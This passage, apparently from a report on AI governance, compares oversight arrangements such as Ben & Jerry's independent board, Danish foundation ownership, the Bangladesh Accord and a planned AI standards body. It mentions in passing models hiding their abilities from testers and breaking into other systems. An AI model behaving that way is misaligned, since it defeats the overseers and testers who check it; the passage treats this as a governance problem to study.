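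The case shows how a deadline for suing can protect gradual change. OpenAI altered its structure in stages between 2019 and 2025. An objector who sues at an early stage may not yet have any harm to point to, but may miss the deadline by waiting to see whether harm occurs.

Musk was also an awkward defender of the public interest because he owned a competitor. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that OpenAI argued he had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival, a defence the jury didn't reach. Few people can pay for a case like this, and those who can may well have interests of their own. California's attorney general had already obtained safety conditions from OpenAI without a trial.

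### The promise to Ben & Jerry's

In April 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever agreed to buy Ben & Jerry's, which was known for its political campaigns, for $326 million. The deal included an independent board to look after Ben & Jerry's social mission, according to *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact* (Clark, 2000). The merger agreement set out the board's protections in detail. Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen later submitted the agreement to a court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022).

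The board had 11 seats, seven of them for independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever's American subsidiary had to elect the people they chose, and could remove an independent director only if a majority of the seven asked in writing. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission. It could also block the chief executive's decisions on new products, marketing and the use of the trademark if it reasonably judged that they damaged the essential integrity of the brand.

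Unilever kept control of finances and operations. It had the final say on the annual business plan and could appoint and dismiss the chief executive after consulting a board committee. Unilever's lawyer at the time, Ronald Soiefer, thought the arrangement unusual because it was perpetual. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, as quoted in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed jointly with the independent directors.

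The arrangement worked for about two decades. By the directors' account, they kept a Vermont factory open, resisted cheaper ingredients and ruled out genetically modified ones. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The next year, Unilever responded by selling the rights to the brand there without the board's consent. The directors sued, but a judge refused to block the sale (Legal Insurrection, 2022). In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay for human rights work and Palestinian farming.

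The dispute resumed after about a year. The directors allege that in December 2023 Unilever blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. They sued again in November 2024, and allege that in January 2025 Unilever blocked a post because it mentioned Donald Trump. According to their brief, the head of Unilever's ice cream business, Peter ter Kulve, told the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, Dave Stever, "You need to fix your board," and threatened to dismiss him if its members didn't change. Unilever announced in March 2025 that it would replace Stever. The company denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

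### The purge after the spin-off

On 6 December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. Within ten days, it adopted new eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, including a nine-year limit that counted years already served.

Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, who had joined in 2008, lost her seat immediately. Two others had to leave by the end of the year. In their brief, the directors also accuse Magnum of changing the quorum so that the board could meet without any independent directors, and of turning away a new director days after ter Kulve had welcomed him.

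Magnum distinguished between removing directors, which the contract forbade, and declaring them ineligible. It described the changes as "wholly aligned with the merger agreement and standard corporate governance" in ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. That claim has some support, since Britain's corporate governance code also treats more than nine years' service as a possible threat to a director's independence. But Magnum introduced the nine-year limit during a lawsuit, and according to the brief, most of the directors it removed had served for less than nine years.

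On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, ruling that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He acknowledged that the clauses giving the board its authority were "in tension with" those limiting the directors' power to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*).

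The ruling leaves the board with duties it can't enforce. Ben & Jerry's itself is a party to the merger agreement, but its owner picks the chief executive, who would have to decide to sue that owner. The directors had warned that this would make Unilever's promises "illusory", which seems right as a criticism of the contract.

The agreement's drafters knew how to avoid this problem, since one section names outsiders who can enforce particular clauses. Directors can sue over their own removal. Two named individuals, acting together, can enforce the company's living-wage policy, and Unilever's subsidiary must pay their reasonable legal fees. Nobody outside the company received a similar right to enforce the social mission. Adding a sentence or two in 2000 to grant that right might have prevented the dismissal of several claims.

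The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own right over payments that they say Unilever missed. Without waiting for the outcome, Magnum named three new independent directors five days after the ruling and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement.

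According to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026), the new directors have worked on causes including civil rights, economic equity and free speech. They may prove independent-minded, but they know what happened to the people they replaced.

The arrangement lasted 21 years, a long time by the standards of AI oversight boards, partly because of the contract. It failed after the board took a position that embarrassed its owner internationally. An AI oversight board that blocked a major release would strain its relationship with its owner much sooner.

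### Paying for a board that disagrees

The foundation's money was vulnerable from the start. The merger agreement required Ben & Jerry's to make charitable contributions of $1.1 million a year, rising with inflation and sales. This formula worked well because nobody had to ask Unilever for a budget. The foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, but the payments were guaranteed only for the first ten. After that, they could stop if the foundation's work ceased to be "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

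During the second lawsuit, Unilever ordered the foundation's first audit in 24 years and, according to the directors' brief, withheld most of a year's money until the audit was finished. Magnum then demanded term limits for the foundation's trustees and restrictions on their criticism of the company. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the foundation had warned about its future and that Magnum had replied that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money.

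An AI oversight board needs money that doesn't depend on the company's approval of its work. Paying into an irrevocable trust, as Meta does, protects money already paid but not the next instalment. An endowment also protects future funding. A board that costs $10 million a year and spends 4% of its endowment annually needs $250 million. That would be hard for a start-up to find, but it is about 0.2% of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sale. Because a company that endows a board can no longer cut its budget for wasteful spending, somebody else should audit the board's accounts.

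Another option is to have several companies pay. If five contribute equally and one withdraws in protest, the board loses a fifth of its income, which it can probably survive. This works less well when the companies all want the same thing, as five AI developers might if they all prefer an overseer who approves releases quickly. Charitable donors have preferences too. A levy set by a fixed formula, such as a small share of each company's revenue, would reduce the board's need to please its funders.

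The budget should also cover legal costs, because a board that has standing but can't afford a lawyer is little better off than one with no standing. AI companies could copy the merger agreement's promise to pay for good-faith enforcement and deposit the money in advance, since a company already in a dispute may refuse to pay.

### When a foundation owns the company

Denmark has gone furthest in giving control of companies to bodies that nobody can buy. Foundations control several of its largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Nobody owns these foundations, their founders can't take the shares back, and a public authority supervises them. Their boards usually look after the company and give money to good causes.

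Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), he examined the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones did about as well as the rest. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Rose reached a similar conclusion about companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange, after adjusting returns for risk.

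Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that foundation-owned companies keep the same owner for longer, replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. Advocates usually quote the 40-year survival rate from this research, which is about 60% for foundation-owned companies and about 10% for others.

The survival gap probably exaggerates how much foundations help companies survive. Founders rarely give a foundation a company that is about to fail, and many companies are already old and successful when they change hands. Suppose 1,000 companies start up, 100 of them reach the age of 20, and 60 of those reach 60. A foundation that took over the 100 survivors at 20 would have a 40-year survival rate of 60% even if it did nothing to help them. Researchers can compare companies of similar age and size, but they can't easily adjust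 for a founder's reasons for choosing a foundation. A few very large successes, Novo Nordisk above all, also affect any average weighted by size.

The research is better evidence against the common objection that a company will decline if nobody with a personal stake in its profits controls it. Danish foundations have controlled companies for decades without such a decline. They can also be forceful. In the autumn of 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds most of Novo Nordisk's votes, forced out the company's chair and six other directors because it wanted faster change. Its reasons were commercial, though, and none of these studies measures whether foundations stop companies from doing profitable things that harm the public.

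### Protecting bad overseers

Every protection described so far also makes it harder to remove overseers who are lazy, abusive or wrong. In September 2026 Magnum accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" and of fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She had already sued Unilever for defamation, alleging that the company had run a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026).

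If Magnum is right, the contract protected a bad chair, since only her fellow independent directors could have asked for her removal. If Mittal is right, an owner tried to get rid of a critic by ruining her reputation. The people who write a board's rules can't know which kind of dispute will arise, so the rules have to produce a tolerable result in either case.

Staggered terms give a board some protection from whoever controls appointments. Suppose a board has nine members who each serve six years, and three seats come up every two years. Whoever controls appointments then needs two rounds to win a majority, which gives outsiders at least two years to notice what is happening. Replacing a bad majority takes just as long, though. If members choose their own successors, staggering may do nothing to change the board's outlook.

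Removal for cause works faster, but the outcome depends on who decides what counts as cause. The rules could list the grounds, such as fraud, harassment, an undisclosed conflict of interest or repeated absence, and state that disagreeing with the company is never one of them. An arbitrator acceptable to both sides would then hear the evidence. In their brief, the directors say Unilever chose the investigator itself, and argue that the two sides should have picked one together. A neutral hearing in 2025 might have settled whether Mittal should stay, but a hearing on these grounds wouldn't help with an honest member who was bad at the job.

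Scheduled reviews are better suited to that problem. Outside reviewers could examine the board's record every five years, for example, and publish proposals. These would take effect only if the company and the board both consented or, if they disagreed, if a third party named in advance consented. Fixing the date stops a company from announcing a review the week after a decision it dislikes.

Sunset clauses, under which a board's powers expire unless somebody renews them, are the riskiest option. They make sense for untested powers with unpredictable effects, but they let a company end oversight by doing nothing. The ten-year guarantee for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation worked much like a sunset clause. Unilever gained discretion in 2010 and didn't use it for about 15 years, but still had it when the dispute came. A safer version would have the powers continue unless an outside party agreed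 to end them.

An AI company could reasonably combine staggered terms, a neutral arbitrator and a five-year review. It might still be stuck for several years with an honest but overly cautious board while its competitors released many generations of models. The company could limit the resulting delays without removing the board's power by letting each halt lapse after, for example, 90 days unless the board renewed it and published its reasons.

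## Sharing oversight power with civil society

A well-drafted contract can protect overseers from a company's owners, but it doesn't determine whom the overseers represent. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Neither company reserves a seat or a vote for unions, rights groups or consumer bodies. In forestry and clothing, similar organisations have won power over companies, and the terms they obtained are a useful guide to what civil society could ask of AI developers.

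### Arnstein's ladder of participation

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on public participation in urban programmes and watched city officials invite poor residents onto committees that decided nothing. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked such arrangements on eight rungs by how much residents could change the outcome.

Arnstein called the two lowest rungs of her ladder of citizen participation, manipulation and therapy, "nonparticipation", because officials used them to win residents over or to treat them as the problem. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, "tokenism", because residents may speak, and may even sit on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents share or hold power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

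Most proposals for civil society's role in AI companies fall between the fourth and seventh rungs of Arnstein's ladder. A company that asks for comments and then does as it likes is consulting. One that gives outsiders a few seats but lets the other members outvote them is placating them, and Arnstein was scathing about boards with a few "hand-picked" poor members. Votes that can block a decision amount to partnership, in which neither side can change the rules alone. Arnstein's ladder has no separate rung for agreements that a court or arbitrator will enforce, but enforcement stops a partnership from reverting to placation or consultation when the company loses interest.

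How much power civil society groups get from their seats depends heavily on the voting rule. If they hold three seats on a nine-member panel and approving a release takes five votes, the other six members can ignore them. If approval takes seven votes, the three can block a release by voting together. But if the company may release by default and halting a release takes seven votes, the three have very little power, because they need four of the other six members to vote with them.

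Arnstein admitted that her ladder of citizen participation was a simplification and that neither residents nor officials were a single bloc. The ladder also ranks forms of participation only by how much power they give residents, not by the quality of the decisions.

### Four arrangements compared

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets standards for responsible forestry and licenses a label for wood and paper. Members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) promise to protect users' privacy and free expression against government demands. The Partnership on AI brings technology companies together with nonprofits to write guidance on AI. The Bangladesh Accord made clothing brands responsible for fire and building safety in the factories that supply them.

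| | Seats | Voting rule | Funding | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Environmental, social and economic chambers, a third of the votes each | A motion needs a majority in every chamber | Mostly fees from certified companies | Loss of the label |
| Global Network Initiative | Half for companies, half for rights groups, investors and academics | Consensus if possible, a supermajority for major decisions | Mostly company dues, some grants | Expulsion |
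| Partnership on AI | Equal numbers from companies and nonprofits on its first full board | Board votes, but its guidance binds nobody | Company contributions and grants | None of substance |
| Bangladesh Accord | Equal numbers from unions and brands, with a neutral chair | Majority, with appeal to arbitration | Brands, in proportion to what they buy | An arbitration award that courts can enforce |

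The FSC has the most carefully designed voting system of the four. Each chamber splits its votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries. The economic chamber's share stays at a third however many members join, so timber companies can't gain power by recruiting more timber companies. A bare majority of one chamber, which is about a sixth of the total vote, can defeat a motion that everybody else supports.

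This gives environmental groups strong control over the standards but much less over what happens in forests. Companies hire and pay the auditors who certify them. Greenpeace International, a founding member, let its membership lapse in 2018, complaining that the FSC applied its standards unevenly. Studies of whether certification reduces deforestation have had mixed results. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no clear effect in Mexico. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) found that certification had cut deforestation by about five percentage points.

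### Why two rights groups walked out

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Yahoo had earlier given the Chinese authorities information that helped them jail a journalist. Every few years, each member company picks an outside assessor from an approved list and pays them to examine how it handles government demands. The GNI's board reads the assessment and votes on whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the GNI's principles. In January 2014 the board announced that all three founding companies had passed.

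The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was also a founding member but resigned in October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about US surveillance. EFF wrote that it could no longer sign joint statements when the government had blocked the companies from telling fellow members crucial facts. It objected mainly to this government-imposed secrecy. A board seat was little use to EFF if the law barred company representatives from answering its questions.

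Access Now, which defends the digital rights of people at risk, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 because it had seen no sign that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and several member companies sold or were developing facial recognition.

The partnership's board began with equal numbers of corporate and nonprofit directors. In 2017 the nonprofit directors included people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation, as well as Dario Amodei of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Amodei now runs Anthropic, so a director's classification can quickly become outdated. But classifying directors more accurately would not have kept Access Now from leaving, because the partnership made no binding decisions. Nonprofit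 directors had half the votes, but only on voluntary guidelines, which can't stop a company from selling a product.

Both organisations carried on after EFF and Access Now left. The two groups kept their freedom to criticise, and each probably had more influence than it would have had by staying, though nobody can test that.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Brands' auditors had inspected factories in the building without catching the danger. Within weeks two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions signed the Accord with dozens of clothing brands. More than 200 brands eventually signed.

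The agreement worked roughly as follows. Brands disclosed which factories supplied them. A chief safety inspector, independent of the brands, unions and factories, sent engineers to each factory and published their findings with a deadline for repairs. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. A committee of union and company representatives, with a chair from the International Labour Organization, ran the programme. Each brand paid according to how much clothing it bought, up to $500,000 a year.

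If a union thought a brand was breaking the agreement, it could take the complaint to the committee and then to binding arbitration. In 2016, the two federations used this process to accuse two brands of failing to make suppliers fix hazards on time. The tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims. A credible case was enough to get both brands to settle without an award. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

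Some American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, had set up a rival programme that also inspected factories but gave unions no share of control. This suggests that the unions won the Accord's concessions by bargaining, rather than because safe buildings required them. The unions were in an unusually strong position because the disaster had just happened and photographs had shown brands' labels in the rubble.

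The Accord also lost power over time. It ran for five years, and a follow-up agreement met resistance from factory owners and the Bangladeshi courts. In 2020 a new council took over the inspections, and factory owners joined brands and unions on its board, which cut the unions' share of the seats from half to a third. The brands' own obligations survived because brands and unions signed a new international agreement in 2021.

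An AI company could sign a similar agreement with a union or a coalition of rights groups, committing it to publish evaluations by a certain date, fix any problems an independent inspector finds, and accept arbitration if it doesn't. Nothing in the technology prevents this, but clothing brands signed because they feared customers and unions, and no civil society coalition has had that kind of power over an AI developer.

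### What MSI Integrity found in 40 initiatives

Researchers call organisations such as the FSC and the GNI multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and civil society groups jointly run a voluntary standard. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, studied these initiatives for about a decade. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) compares 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments, looking at their rules on who governs, how they monitor members and what recourse injured people have. It also draws on interviews and closer evaluations of individual initiatives.

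Only five of the 40 initiatives MSI Integrity examined, or about 13%, had people from affected populations on their governing bodies. Farm workers, factory workers and people living near mines were mostly absent from the organisations meant to protect them, and professional advocates sat in their place. MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives were useful for dialogue and learning but had failed to hold companies to account or provide remedies. It recommended public regulation, and agreements in which workers or communities have the central role.

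The study is much stronger on design than on results. Rules and the allocation of seats are easy to compare across 40 organisations, but the comparison can't establish how much worse companies would have behaved without an initiative. Some companies may also have joined because they already behaved better than their rivals. The count is still relevant when an AI company announces that it will include "civil society", because inviting a well-known nonprofit doesn't bring in moderators, patients or tenants whom an algorithm has turned down.

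### What civil society did in OpenAI's restructuring

Civil society groups had no formal role at OpenAI when it tried to free its business from its nonprofit's control, but they still influenced the outcome. As early as January 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen wrote to California's attorney general to ask whether OpenAI was still acting as a charity. If it wasn't, the group wanted him to consider dissolving the nonprofit and moving its assets to independent charities.

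Two coalitions formed in 2025. EyesOnOpenAI, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, brought together more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups. Its main concern was the value of the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI, a charitable asset that in effect belonged to the public. It wanted the attorney general to establish the stake's full value and place it in genuinely independent hands. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former OpenAI staff and legal advocates, was more concerned with who held power over the company. In an open letter that April, it asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. Geoffrey Hinton was among the signatories.

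Meanwhile, in April 2025, OpenAI had appointed a nonprofit commission to advise on its charitable work. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors, convened it, and its members included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers, and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, a health foundation. The commission heard from more than 500 people and organisations and reported in July. It urged OpenAI to give its nonprofit substantial resources and to involve communities in using them. OpenAI then announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups.

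The commissioners were respected, and their consultation seems to have been thorough. But OpenAI had chosen them and asked them how the nonprofit should help communities, while the coalitions were asking who should control OpenAI. The commission counts as consultation or placation on Arnstein's ladder.

In May 2025, before the commission reported, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The final terms in October met some of the outside groups' demands.

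| Demand | In the final terms? |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the nonprofit in control of the business | Yes, mainly through its right to appoint directors |
| Put the mission ahead of profit | Only on safety and security |
| Separate the charity's leaders from the company's | Partly, since most directors could still sit on both boards |
| Move the full value of the charity's assets to an independent charity | No, the renamed OpenAI Foundation kept a 26% stake |
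| Publish the documents that define the nonprofit's powers | Partly |

The coalitions did best when they asked the attorneys general to use a power they already had. A state attorney general can refuse to let a charity give up control of its main asset, but has no obvious basis for giving a labour federation a board seat. None of the groups gained a seat, a vote or a right to enforce the terms. Their influence depended on the attorneys general's power and ended after a year.

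Some of them also suffered for taking part. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was involved. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, one of the seven, said that insurers had since refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute. A large company can deal with a year of legal letters much more easily than a nonprofit with a handful of staff.

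### The standards body that three AI companies are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been designing a body to oversee the whole industry. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July 2026 essay by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. He proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a regulator.

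Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body under federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also objected, and the order stalled. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

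OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In mid-October, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) said they were still building it.

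SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. According to 李, it would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to others, including the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also hadn't settled who could join. Meta and most developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

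The companies would pay for SAFA. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out its enforcement powers, so it is unknown what it could do to a member that failed a test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find and a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks. Of SAFA's reported functions, incident reporting comes closest to telling outsiders about failed checks, but none reported so far would require companies to fix the problems.

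No account of the plan mentions seats for civil society. The working group has discussed filling the leading posts with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI; and investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who runs the testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano were on the list for science adviser. The group had not yet approached some of these people.

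Barnes and Christiano would bring technical knowledge that many overseers lack, but both would need to resolve conflicts between their roles. METR might seek certification from a body that Barnes advised. Christiano already sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he would help set standards for a company whose releases he also oversees.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private organisation funded by fees from the firms it regulates. It writes rules, examines about 3,300 firms, and can fine a broker or ban one from the industry. SAFA appears to share this basic design, but FINRA has three features that nobody has reported for SAFA.

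The by-laws of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) require "public" governors, who have no significant ties to the industry, to outnumber the industry's governors on its board. Federal law bars most brokers from dealing with the public unless they join FINRA, so a firm that dislikes a ruling can't leave and carry on trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects its work.

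Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA is unlikely to get an equivalent. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't exercise government power without government supervision. So Congress could not easily make SAFA a compulsory regulator without also giving it a government supervisor.

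Even with SEC oversight, FINRA is a weak model of public participation. Its board chooses the public governors, many of whom have come from finance, universities or government. Investors elect none of them, while brokerage firms elect seven of the industry's governors. FINRA also makes serious mistakes. A committee it set up in 2009 found that FINRA examiners had missed opportunities to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud.

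SAFA could still gain some force by contract. Each company could agree to delay any model that failed a test, deposit money it would forfeit if it broke the agreement, and accept arbitration, as the clothing brands did. Antitrust law complicates this, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel. Companies outside the agreement could also release their models first. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry that keeps rivals, particularly open-source developers, out of standard-setting.

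### Who counts as an outsider in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a two-page accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the text almost clause by clause. Each company commits to four layers of control:

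1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

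Outsiders appear only in the third layer, as auditors. The text gives no role to unions, rights groups, consumer bodies or people affected by AI systems. It treats the public as an audience that is supposed to gain confidence from the four layers. The fourth layer calls for independent directors, but the text doesn't define independence or specify who should appoint them.

Each company also finds its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those meetings could produce a common method, but the accord reserves no place in them for anyone else.

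The accord also sets no penalties for breaking it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), he also suggested that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". Days later he named Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, to a new "Super Intelligence Force" that manages the government's relations with the companies. The commission was already investigating several of the signatories.

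This gives the government some leverage, but not necessarily in favour of caution. Austin thinks the accord may work as informal permission for rivals to coordinate on safety, which the administration could withdraw if they used it to slow down. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these delayed AI development. A poll can't show which standards people want, but this one suggests that a body with a public vote would have leaned towards more caution than the accord did.

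### Who chose these groups?

Companies can reasonably object to sharing power with civil society because nobody elected the rights groups either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation answers to its board and donors. The San Francisco Foundation can claim deep knowledge of its region, but a teenager in Lagos who uses ChatGPT has no more say over the foundation than over OpenAI. A company that picks the groups can choose friendly ones, and if groups volunteer instead, the loudest and best funded get the seats.

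Letting constituencies choose their own representatives would limit a company's control over its oversight board. Under the Bangladesh Accord, unions chose the union members, and members of the FSC's three chambers vote for the directors who represent them. An AI company could reserve seats for unions, disability organisations, consumer bodies and security researchers, and let each group hold its own election. The company would then have no say over who fills the seats, but it would still have to decide which constituencies get them, and that choice is political. For example, a seat for "creators" might go to a record label or to illustrators whose work trained the model.

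Arnstein thought partnership worked best when residents had an organised base that could hold their leaders to account. Unions fit this well because members can vote their officials out. Most AI advocacy groups lack such a base, and few people who have lost a loan or a benefit because of an algorithm know that others have too. They might need help organising before anyone could represent them.

### Money and technical skill

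Civil society groups also need money, and their funding often creates conflicts of interest. The GNI and the Partnership on AI rely on money from the companies they are meant to influence. Charitable funding avoids that problem, but donors can have their own ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety groups, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and years later went to work for Anthropic. Even an honest organisation may hesitate to criticise either company if it depends on a donor with such ties.

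The Accord's formula reduced this dependence because a brand that lost an argument couldn't cut its contribution in response. A levy on AI companies, set by a similar formula, could pay for representatives' time, travel and research, so they wouldn't have to serve unpaid as DeepMind's reviewers did at first.

Engineers most often object that civil society representatives lack technical skill, but an oversight body can hire experts to advise them. A tenants' organiser can't tell whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers, just as union officials in Bangladesh couldn't tell whether a concrete column was about to fail. The Accord hired engineers to find out, and union and brand representatives decided what should happen to factories that ignored the engineers. Arnstein similarly argued that residents needed enough money to hire, and dismiss, their own technicians and lawyers.

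This division of labour would work better for some AI decisions than others. Once testers have estimated how often a medical chatbot gives harmful advice, patients can judge whether the risk is worth taking at least as well as engineers can. When experts disagree about what a test means, as they do over signs of deception in models, lay members would have to choose which experts to believe.

### Randomly selected citizens

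Another way to address the question of who chose these groups is to pick members by lot. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had a judge as chair and 99 members, whom a polling company recruited to reflect the population. It heard experts and campaigners over several weekends and recommended allowing abortion, which the constitution then largely prohibited. Voters approved the change in 2018 by about two to one. But the assembly had to replace seven members after it emerged that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts.

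AI companies have tried weaker forms of public participation. In 2022 Meta and Stanford University gathered more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. Both exercises produced considered opinions from people who aren't usually asked. Neither company had promised to act on those opinions, so in Arnstein's terms the exercises were well-run consultations.

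A panel with power would have to be fairly large. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a random panel of 12 people has a 28% chance of containing none of its members, while a panel of 50 has a chance of about 0.5%. Organisers can also set quotas for age, region or education. A bigger panel costs more and takes longer, so it is much better suited to annual questions, such as how much risk a company may accept in return for a more capable model, than to a release decision due within days.

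Citizens chosen by lot don't have to protect a career or please donors, but their role ends once they decide, and nobody can hold them responsible for the decision. They also depend heavily on whoever writes the question and selects the witnesses. Organised groups are better at the long, dull work of reading reports and noticing when a company has changed its rules. An AI company could use both by letting constituencies nominate permanent members and letting a randomly selected panel of citizens question and reject the nominees. The company would pay for the process but have no vote in it.

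## How to tell a transfer of authority from the appointment of sympathetic members

A company can give outsiders seats and real votes without losing any control if the people it appoints already agree with it. In the 1940s, the sociologist Philip Selznick described how this works in a study of an American government agency that built dams. Later researchers have measured the effects of friendly appointments on ordinary corporate boards and central banks, and their methods give outside observers several ways to test an AI company's claim that it has handed over power.

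### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

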